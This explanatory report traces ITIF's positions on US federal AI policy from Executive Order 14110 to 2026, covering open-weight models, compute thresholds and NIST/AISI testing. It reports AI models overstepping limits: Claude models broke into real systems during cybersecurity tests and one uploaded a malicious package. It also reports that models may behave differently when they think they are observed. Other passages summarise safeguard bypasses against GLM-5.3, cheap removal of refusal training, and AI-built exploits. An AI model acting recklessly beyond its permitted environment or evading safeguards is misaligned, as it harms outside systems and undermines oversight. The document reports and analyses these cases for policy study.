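# ITIF positions on US federal AI policy from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

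## The 2023 executive order and ITIF's qualified welcome

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that argues for adopting new technology quickly and regulating it lightly. Most of its work on artificial intelligence comes from its Center for Data Innovation (the Center). Between 2023 and 2025, the two commented on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, the government's inquiry into AI models that anyone can download, AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025.

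### ITIF, its funders and its methods

ITIF says public policy "should almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". It also wants government to fund research and skills, wants agencies to adopt new technology, and accepts regulation that achieves a reasonable public goal while hindering innovation as little as possible.

Corporations, foundations and individuals fund ITIF's work. ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, included Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA in July 2026, along with companies in other industries, such as Pfizer and Walmart. The list does not give individual amounts or show who donated in 2023. Several of these donors build large AI models or sell the chips that run them, so they have a direct interest in the rules that ITIF comments on. ITIF cites an internal code of ethics and its editorial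 independence.

Robert Atkinson, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar spoke for ITIF on the order. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it until 4 May 2026, when Castro succeeded him as president (ITIF, 2026). In 2023 Castro was a vice president of ITIF and director of the Center. Omaar, then the Center's senior policy analyst, wrote the main statement. Her ITIF profile, *Hodan Omaar*, lists a degree in economics and mathematics and earlier consulting work on technology and risk. She has since left.

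Think tanks have no formal power over policy, so they work by persuasion. They issue press statements within hours of an announcement, giving reporters something to quote. They also file comments with agencies, which is slower. An agency requests comments by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with a list of questions and a closing date. When NIST (2023) asked for help with its tasks under Biden's order, it allowed six weeks, set a limit of 25 pages, and warned that every reply would become part of the public record. It also told respondents that it preferred specific, actionable information to general statements about challenges.

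Agencies can disregard the comments they receive, though some explain their choices. In late 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, took comments on a draft memorandum about agencies' own use of AI. It answered them in March 2024 in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). In mid-2023, before Biden signed the executive order, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) responded to a White House request for comments on national AI priorities and cited its own 2018 call for a national AI strategy.

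### What the order contained

An executive order is a president's directive to federal agencies. It has the force of law, but only within powers Congress has already granted, as James Lewis and two co-authors pointed out in *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

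The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) ranges from visas to robocalls. Its key term for the later disputes is the "dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output). It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples:

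- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests still counts if the underlying ability is there.

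Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to report to the federal government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national security. The reports had to cover training plans, the ownership and protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find flaws and harmful outputs.

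Dangerous abilities are hard to establish before a model exists, but a developer can estimate in advance how much computation its training will take. Until the Commerce Department wrote more precise conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The compute threshold does not match the definition exactly, because a model trained with less computation might be dangerous and one trained with more might be harmless.

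The order gave NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, most of the technical work and 270 days to do it. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks, and another companion on secure software development. It also had to set guidelines for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. The Commerce Department itself had 240 days to report on ways to trace, label and detect AI-generated content.

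Another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had 270 days to consult the public and advise the president on dual-use models with widely available weights. The Center joined that consultation in 2024. Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue rules for the government's own use of AI. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would follow minimum practices such as checking data quality, monitoring systems in use and offering human review of adverse decisions. Biden also discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI.

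Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) separately from the order, in London on 1 November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, and it later became the government's main tester of advanced models.

### Three reactions in two days

The Center for Data Innovation published Omaar's statement, *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* (2023), on the day Biden signed the order. Omaar welcomed the "long-awaited guidance for AI oversight" and described the United States as an emerging global leader in AI governance. But she cautioned that Biden had called for new standards in areas where researchers had no simple solutions, and said the measures to spread AI through the economy were too small.

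She approved of the order's provisions for adopting AI in education, health care and government, but thought that adoption at scale needed far more investment and more detailed policy. She did not say how much more investment was needed or name a programme to provide it, so this complaint is harder to test than her other one. It does follow directly from ITIF's principles, because a group that sees innovation as the main source of rising incomes will judge an AI policy by how much AI it gets into use, as well as by the harm it prevents.

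Castro was blunter, telling Politico that "there's a huge gap between goals and reality throughout the EO." ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023) reproduces the remark without explanation, but Omaar's statement suggests what Castro may have meant. People outside ITIF saw a similar problem. In *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, a collection of comments from Brookings Institution scholars, Cameron Kerry called the order a full mobilization of the federal government and expected it to strain agencies' capacity to master AI.

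Atkinson praised the White House for running a full interagency process but told the Washington Examiner, as ITIF records, that "a better way to do this would be to have Congress weigh in". There is a case for his view, because an executive order cannot give agencies new powers and the next president can cancel it, as President Trump did on 20 January 2025. But Lewis and his co-authors at CSIS thought privacy legislation unlikely and believed Biden had turned to executive power because Congress had failed to legislate. Waiting for a statute in October 2023 would probably have meant having no federal AI policy of this breadth for some time.

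Other groups' reactions were much less mixed. James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, condemned a "broad expansion of government oversight" in *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility* (2023) and compared it with European technology policy, though he liked the provisions on skilled immigration. NetChoice, a technology trade group, dismissed the order as a "red tape wishlist". By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) applauded a "landmark" action and singled out the required disclosure of safety tests and the measures against algorithmic discrimination.

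ITIF stood between them, though closer to the supporters than its preference for light regulation might suggest. This was partly because it focused on the order's voluntary parts. Omaar presented the order as advice to companies to follow NIST's framework, watermark AI-generated content, consider the training data and include red-teaming in tests. Her statement does not mention the reporting duty, the Defense Production Act or the 10^26 threshold, which made up the compulsory part.

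In a Brookings collection, Mark MacCarthy saw the same voluntary provisions as the order's weakness, because companies could ignore most of them outside national security. John Villasenor, in the same collection, argued that the mandatory provisions stretched the Defense Production Act and warned that a government register of model weights and computing clusters would give foreign spies a list of targets. Omaar addressed neither argument. Her welcome is good evidence of ITIF's view of voluntary standards but very thin evidence of its view of mandatory reporting. The Center judged the order as a whole more harshly in 2025, after Trump had revoked it.

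### Did the techniques exist?

Omaar's most specific claim was that Biden had ordered standards for things nobody yet knew how to do well, such as red-teaming, screening orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and detecting AI-generated content. She argued that companies had often failed to adopt such solutions because they did not exist, and concluded that the federal government should keep funding research.

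The order's drafters had anticipated some of this. Until NIST produced its guidance, companies only had to report the results of whatever relevant red-team tests they had run. On AI-generated content, the Commerce Department first had to survey existing tools and the potential for better ones. On synthetic DNA, the White House science office had to work out which sequences were dangerous and how to verify that a supplier's screening worked. In that case the order did set a requirement before the methods were ready, because federal funders of life-science research would then have to make grant recipients buy only from suppliers that followed the resulting framework.

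NIST's own questions support Omaar's view and suggest that the agency was not close to having a standard. Seven weeks after the signing, it asked the public what red-teaming could and could not find, who should sit on a red team, and whether to test a model, a whole system or a particular deployment. It also asked how well labels on AI-generated content survived editing and how easily malicious users could get around them.

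NIST also finished the documents that organize known management practice sooner than its misuse guidance, which depended on new ways of measuring danger. Red-teaming guidelines were due on 26 July 2024, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Seeks Comment on Safe, Secure AI Guidelines* (2024). On that day NIST released an initial draft on managing the misuse of dual-use models and described its guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming as still in development. By January 2025, NIST (2025) listed final reports on generative AI, secure software and international standards, but the misuse guidance was still a draft.

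NIST finalized its report on AI-generated content on 20 November 2024, but the draft's subtitle, "An Overview of Technical Approaches to Digital Content Transparency" (NIST, 2024), describes a survey of methods rather than a standard that a company could meet or fail.

By 2026 the leading developers routinely red-teamed their models, but largely by methods they chose themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order. Trump's order also widens government oversight of advanced models on a voluntary basis, without licensing. Detecting AI-generated content is a more stubborn problem, because watermarks and provenance labels help only when a tool's maker applies them and nobody removes them. These conditions are least likely to hold when someone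 sets out to deceive. Omaar's warning has held up well on both subjects, but it concerned timing and research funding, and it gives no reason to think that NIST should have left the work undone.

### From statement to filings

The Center also responded to NIST's request under the order. Its filing is dated 2 February 2024, the closing day, and appears on NIST's list of respondents alongside submissions from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and EPIC.

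OMB issued its rules for agencies on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order, and then asked how contracts for AI should reflect them. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024), filed on 29 April, accepted the new minimum practices and credited them with helping agencies spot threats to privacy and civil rights. To reduce friction in purchasing, the Center recommended that OMB support a menu of voluntary standard contract terms, modeled on clauses that the city of Amsterdam drew up in 2018 and that the European Union was adapting. It advised against copying the European wording that obliges suppliers to guarantee complete and error-free data, a guarantee it considered often impossible and often unnecessary. Under its proposal, vendors would test accuracy and reliability, and agencies would assess the effects in their own setting.

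On adoption, the filing also cited a 2021 government report that about 87 percent of federal contracts for robotic process automation, software that takes over routine office tasks, had gone to companies in Virginia and New York. The Center blamed a contracting process that favoured firms already familiar with it, and proposed a single website for all federal AI contracts. The figure covers one narrow kind of software and does not show whether those firms' products were worse. The Center partly conceded the latter point when it wrote that proximity did not "necessarily" mean the best systems.

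## Open model weights: the 2024 NTIA inquiry

A month before its procurement filing, the Center had addressed another question from Biden's order, whether the government should limit the release of powerful models that anyone can download. A developer that keeps its weights private sells access through a website or a programming interface, so it can watch for misuse and cut users off. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model, train it further on new data (fine-tuning) and share it.

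NTIA asked nine groups of questions in its February 2024 notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, and gave the public 30 days to answer. It asked how to define "widely available" and how the risks of open models compare with those of closed models and other sources of information. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and whether the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations would stay useful.

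### The Center's case against restrictions

In a filing Castro signed on 27 March, the Center urged NTIA not to restrict open models. It argued that restrictions would do little about the risks but would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive (Castro 2024).

Castro based a definition of "widely available" on the Internal Revenue Service rule for when a nonprofit has made its records public. Under that rule, the nonprofit must tell people how to download a document, supply an exact copy, and let anyone open it without a fee or special equipment. By analogy, a model on a public repository such as Hugging Face would count as widely available even if few people had downloaded it. A "gated" model, which users must request permission to download, would count if the site approved every request automatically.

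This test is easier to apply than a download count, which changes daily and misses copies shared privately. But it assumes that the developer chose to publish the weights, and weights also leak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization concerned with losing control of advanced AI, cited the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model in its own filing (MIRI, 2024). The condition about equipment is also hard to apply to models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes, so many people could download it but few could run it at home.

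Castro's main argument in the filing was that NTIA should consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A language model can explain how to build a bomb, but a search engine can find similar instructions, and Castro thought it inconsistent to treat the two differently. Castro wanted oversight and research to concentrate on open models that perform much better than closed ones at tasks with serious security risks.

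That last step changes the baseline from search engines to closed AI models. Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so against that baseline they would almost never add risk on ability alone. But people can use open models without a provider who can filter requests or cancel an account. An open model could therefore pass Castro's comparison with closed models and still be far more useful to an attacker than a search engine.

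MIRI also disputed the search-engine comparison, arguing that a model can tailor an explanation to its reader, combine information in ways a search engine cannot, and automate parts of a cyberattack. However, the evidence in 2024 supported Castro's position on weapons of mass destruction. In its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA concluded that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with such weapons than they could already find on the internet.

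Castro wanted regulators to write rules for high-risk uses of AI, not for developing or sharing models. The Department of Transportation could regulate self-driving cars, for example, without regulating image recognition, which has thousands of other uses. This approach works better for users such as car makers, whom a regulator can identify and inspect, than for criminals, who are already breaking the law and can run a downloaded model without being detected.

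For those cases Castro recommended countermeasures close to the harmful act, but named none for biological weapons or cyberattacks. There are some obvious places to intervene against a biological attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials and produce the pathogen, but a cyberattack has no comparable physical step. Castro also cited the bank robber John Dillinger, whose use of getaway cars led the government to improve policing instead of banning cars. But governments later licensed drivers and set safety standards for car makers, so the example also supports regulating the product.

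The filing classed weights as data and asked the government to defend their free movement across borders, as it had long done for other data. Castro warned that restrictions could shut US companies out of foreign markets and give some governments a way to limit speech. Classing weights as data does not show how dangerous they are, since computer viruses are also data. The position also conflicted with US controls on chip exports to China. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2024) pointed out that Chinese laboratories could download models that the chip controls kept them from training.

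### The encryption analogy

Castro's main precedent was the 1990s fight over encryption, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption on national security grounds. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting and signing messages. Its keys of at least 128 bits were stronger than the export rules allowed, and the government investigated Zimmermann before dropping the case. According to Castro, policymakers came to see that the controls did not keep encryption from criminals and left American users and businesses less secure.

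The analogy to encryption software holds best after a model is released. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The French company Mistral distributed its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass copies directly to one another, so removing it from one website would have done little to stop its spread. US law also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model, just as it could not stop foreign programmers from writing encryption software.

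MIRI and Withers instead concluded from the same fact that the decision to release a model matters more, because nobody can undo a mistake. Control before release is also more practical for large models than it was for PGP, because large models need a data centre and PGP did not. Withers expected the cost of training a leading model to pass $1 billion within a few years, which would leave a government with few domestic companies to watch. It would still have no authority over developers abroad.

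The bigger difference is in how the technology can help an attacker. Encryption mainly protects its users. It can hide a criminal's messages, but it does not help plan the crime. Withers drew a related distinction between AI models and ordinary open-source software. Publishing software code lets more people find and fix its flaws, but a powerful model also creates risk through what its operator can do with it. Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can fine-tune the model to improve at a harmful task.

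Defenders can use the same models, and NTIA counted cyber defence among the benefits of open weights. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on the model and the task, so it cannot be inferred from the history of encryption.

### Compute thresholds and emergent abilities

NTIA asked whether the order's compute threshold would be a useful measure of risk in the long term. Castro answered that there was no evidence that models above any such threshold pose novel risks.

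Training a standard language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Two of them go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Multiplying by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

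6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is a little over a third of the order's threshold. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

The example matches the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Llama 3.1 405B matched a score a closed model had first reached 71 days earlier. A developer could therefore publish a model close to the frontier without crossing the threshold.

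Still, Castro held the threshold to too high a standard. Crossing it only triggered the reporting duty, and the reported test results would provide the evidence about risk, so setting the threshold did not require proof that every model above it was dangerous.

Castro was right to distrust a fixed threshold, though. Research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collection found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. A fixed threshold might therefore cover the first model with a dangerous ability but not the smaller ones that follow.

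Developers can also improve a model without enlarging it. The Chinese company Z.ai built its GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This further training also uses compute, but the simple formula above doesn't include it because the formula covers only the initial training on text.

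Castro also wrote that sudden "emergent" abilities now seemed less likely than people had thought, citing *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo. They argued that many apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If an answer counts only when ten tokens in a row are correct, a model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time will answer correctly about 11 percent of the time, and one that gets each token right 95 percent of the time will do so about 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement on individual tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability. Scores that give partial credit remove much of the suddenness.

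This is a good reason to measure abilities more finely, but it offers only limited reassurance about misuse. An exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to an attacker. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later qualified the finding too. It found that performance on some tasks stays near chance until a model's prediction error in training falls below a certain level, even with scores that give partial credit.

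MIRI told NTIA that abilities were known to emerge unexpectedly as models grow, and that nobody had a principled way to predict them. Castro's narrower point that better evaluation would help is compatible with that view, but it does not support confidence that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for regulators to react.

### The opposing filings and NTIA's decision

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for the restriction that Castro opposed. The group's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) makes two main recommendations, to improve forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive and to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second depends on the first, because the government would have to identify a high-risk model before its developer released it.

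MIRI wanted developers to bear the burden of proof and release weights only if they were confident that doing so would cause no significant harm. To assess misuse, testers, including outside ones, would try to get dangerous help from the model using every feasible enhancement. MIRI accepted that the models of early 2024 probably did not threaten catastrophe and that opening them had value for research, but it thought no existing method could rule out hidden abilities. Applied strictly, its standard could block the release of almost any powerful open model, including many harmless ones.

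As a compromise, Withers suggested that while the American lead lasted, the United States could encourage the spread of models close to or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. These critics disagreed with Castro about future models and about how much evidence the government should need before limiting an irreversible release. Their arguments did not depend on existing open models already being dangerous.

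NTIA announced its conclusions on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 comments. It advised the government to monitor the risks but to "refrain from immediately restricting" open weights (NTIA, 2024). In the full report, NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and act if the risks rose, possibly by limiting access to the weights.

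The immediate result was what the Center wanted, and NTIA also adopted marginal risk as its framework. Its adoption is weak evidence of the Center's influence, because NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed on the framework. NTIA's version was more demanding than Castro's. NTIA compared open models with closed ones, with other technologies such as search engines, and with open models already in circulation. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

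Castro and NTIA disagreed more on principle. Castro opposed regulating the development and sharing of models, while NTIA was willing to consider mandatory audits and disclosures for both open and closed models. NTIA also took seriously the possibility that countries such as China would use American model weights for military purposes.

NTIA recognized that, under its plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after a model's release. It therefore proposed using closed models as an early warning, since open ones were likely to show similar abilities within months or years. The value of that warning depends on the length of the gap, which Castro did not estimate in his filing. MIRI put it at roughly two years by comparing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with Mixtral, and Withers thought rising costs and secrecy might widen it.

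### China's lead in 2026

Castro warned that if the United States restricted open models, other nations, including China, would take its place. The federal government did not restrict them, and the 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged them, but Chinese developers took the lead anyway. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of key open-weight releases. The early entries are mostly from Meta and Mistral, the last American one is OpenAI's gpt-oss of August 2025, and all four releases listed for 2026 are Chinese.

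Commercial strategy explains at least part of this. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July 2026. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations host the model, spreading it beyond Moonshot's own machines. The leading US developers, by contrast, kept their weights private.

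Castro's prediction depended on a restriction that was never imposed, so these events neither confirm nor refute it. American restrictions might have widened China's lead, but China took the lead while US rules were permissive. Castro's related warning, that Washington would have less influence over open models built abroad, has held up better. The US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, now tests Chinese models after their release.

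On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's calculation, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka measures the gap from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score, so unreleased models are not counted. Epoch AI used a different index and found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.

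*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that slightly older open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The choice of test affects these estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a gap of about six months overall but only four in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI found the reverse pattern. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. All of these gaps are well short of MIRI's guess of two years.

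The search-engine comparison no longer works for cyberattacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (October 2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry describe giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that the maker of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A search engine could have found the published fixes, but someone would still have needed the skill to turn them into attacks.

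Closed models already had GLM-5.3's abilities, but with much stronger safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, competes with Z.ai and donates to ITIF. Their result is nonetheless consistent with an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

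The gap does give defenders some time. Anthropic first limited its Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. But the gap also limits what restricting access can achieve. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with Western cyber agencies that it is no longer possible to confine powerful offensive AI to benign users. This supports Castro's view that restrictions would be futile, but undermines the reassurance that models add little to existing tools.

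The Center's best argument now rests on NTIA's third comparison, which is with open models already in circulation. Attackers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher overall than Ergo, so withholding Ergo's weights would probably have denied them little. The argument would be weaker for an American open model well ahead of every Chinese one, and Withers advised withholding the weights in that case.

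## What the government should test: NIST and the AI Safety Institute

The Center opposed limits on releasing models but wanted the government to track them after release through AISI, the institute inside NIST. Castro and Omaar developed this position in four texts between April 2024 and March 2025. By the end, they argued that AISI put too much effort into testing models before release and too little into monitoring how they perform in use.

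### Two databases

In *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* (April 2024), Castro asked Congress to have AISI build a national database of AI incidents and another of vulnerabilities in AI models.

Castro wanted to count only AI incidents that cause tangible harm and to send many of the reports to databases that agencies already keep. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, would record when AI had made a product unsafe and describe the system, without needing a separate list of AI recalls. AISI would write common definitions and combine the agencies' records so that analysts could spot patterns across industries. Castro thought the existing private databases had too little money and industry support to do this.

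Castro modelled the idea on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which tracks problems with drugs and medical devices already on sale, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which tracks defects in cars. Both agencies take complaints from the public and require manufacturers to report certain problems. He left open whether AI companies would have to report, although a company has little reason to volunteer evidence of its own failures.

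The FDA is also an awkward precedent for moving attention away from testing before release, because it reviews new drugs and the riskiest devices before they can be sold and tracks problems afterwards as a second safeguard. Car regulation fits the Center's position better, because carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government investigates defects later.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Castro's model for handling AI vulnerabilities was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which has given software flaws standard names since 1999 so that everyone can tell when two companies have found the same one. NIST collects the entries in its National Vulnerability Database. Castro proposed extending this system to AI or building a separate one, with an accepted channel for researchers to disclose their findings.

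He acknowledged that flaws in foundation models differ from ordinary software flaws, but did not explain how a database would handle the difference. A typical CVE entry names a product and its affected versions, and the vendor can usually issue a patch. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards may work on several companies' models, but only some of the time, and further training may make it work less often without stopping it completely. An AI database would therefore have to record how often an attack succeeds and against which models. Deciding what to publish would also be harder, because a detailed entry on a flaw nobody can fix would show attackers how to exploit it.

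### The misuse guidelines

The Center returned to incident reporting in September 2024, when it commented on AISI's draft guidelines for preventing misuse, known as NIST AI 800-1. The draft gave developers voluntary advice on stopping people from using foundation models to cause deliberate harm. Omaar, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, praised it and recommended four changes:

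- distinguish predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots;
- cover systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one agent to the next;
- add a way to report misuse after deployment;
- give different advice for open and closed models.

Omaar's distinction between predictable and context-dependent risks affects the Center's later argument because it implies that tests before release can catch some dangers, but leaves open how many important dangers they can catch. For example, a tester can check before release whether a model that designs medicines could also design poisons. The effect of a chatbot's answer depends much more on who asks and what that person does next.

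The advice on open models also complicates the advice on reporting, because developers cannot see how people use published weights. Reports about open models would have to come from victims, police and security researchers.

AISI issued a second draft on 15 January 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the draft's expanded guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain.

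### Testing systems in use

In *The United States Should Seize the Global AI Stage in California* (October 2024), Omaar called it sensible for Governor Gavin Newsom to have vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models. She argued that the bill's basic flaw was that it tried to identify risky systems solely through assessments before deployment.

That description is overstated. SB 1047 did require developers to assess a model's potential to cause critical harm before releasing it, but it also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The reporting duty was close to what the Center wanted from AISI, except that it was mandatory.

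Omaar mainly argued that a model's harm depends on how people use it, so no test before deployment can fully predict that harm. She wanted AISI and its foreign counterparts, which were due to meet in San Francisco that November, to test systems periodically after deployment.

Omaar's main example was facial recognition. NIST has tested commercial algorithms since 2000, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it measured how well they identified people wearing masks. Some algorithms that did well on unmasked faces did badly on masked ones. Omaar concluded that systems can perform well in controlled tests and still have unexpected problems in real-world use.

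In its first mask study, in 2020, NIST digitally drew masks onto existing photographs and ran the algorithms on them, rather than observing cameras in airports or shops. A vendor that had thought of masks could have run the same test before selling its product. The study is therefore good evidence that testers cannot foresee every condition that will matter and should repeat their tests as conditions change, but weaker evidence that only real use can reveal a failure.

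Omaar recognized that foundation models would need more than this. A face match is either right or wrong, but readers can misunderstand even an accurate summary of health advice. She wanted AISI to study a model's energy use and how people interpret and trust its output. AISI could start by testing how well commercial language models put complex health information into plain language, building on a project NIST had developed for noncommercial systems. Incident reports would help it choose later tests, since nobody can list every use of a general model in advance. Regulators and lawmakers would still decide where people may use these systems.

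This is a reasonable plan for common, visible mistakes. If a chatbot often garbles medical instructions, reports will accumulate, testers can measure the problem, and the developer can correct it.

### Dangers that appear before deployment

The same plan works badly for rare and severe harms. The first report of a biological attack would come after the attack, and even one attack would do too much harm for trial and error to be acceptable. Open weights make the problem worse because, as MIRI told NTIA, nobody can take back a release.

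Testers can also learn about these harms by measuring what a model can do, without predicting how people will behave or how much harm will follow. If a model cannot find and exploit software flaws, nobody can use it for that purpose in any setting. If it can, the developer knows to restrict access or strengthen its safeguards. The main weakness of such tests is that they may miss an ability that better prompts or further training would bring out, so failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one.

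Models can do damage during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

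These incidents are a problem for any safety programme that starts at deployment. But they also give some support to Omaar's doubts about testing, because a model may act differently depending on whether it identifies its surroundings as simulated or real. They strengthen the case for an incident database, provided it covers testing as well as use. Castro's requirement of tangible harm might have excluded a break-in that testers stopped in time.

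That month, in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Castro supported testing by governments and companies for dangerous capabilities, along with better containment and monitoring. He rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that there is no empirical basis for estimating the probability of human extinction and that more capable AI could help researchers find flaws and test safeguards. Castro and the Center's critics had moved closer on testing, but they still disagreed about whether the possibility of catastrophe justifies slowing development while the evidence is incomplete.

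### Federal standards and state laws

By March 2025 AISI's future was uncertain, because the Biden administration had created it and President Trump had revoked Biden's order. Omaar (2025), the Center's response to the new administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, listed seven priorities. The sixth was to "preserve but refocus" the institute.

She asked again for post-deployment evaluations and the two databases, this time citing the National Transportation Safety Board's work on aviation instead of the record of car defects. The board is a more ambitious model because it investigates individual accidents to find their causes, while a database only records them. She also wanted AISI to help develop open-source tools for testing AI. She cited SELinux as a precedent, security software that the National Security Agency (NSA) helped create and that people now use around the world.

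Omaar now also argued that without federal standards, states would respond to AI risks on their own and leave companies with conflicting requirements. AISI cannot make law, but if it supplied sound tests and data on how AI systems perform in practice, legislators could base laws on shared evidence instead of speculative worst cases.

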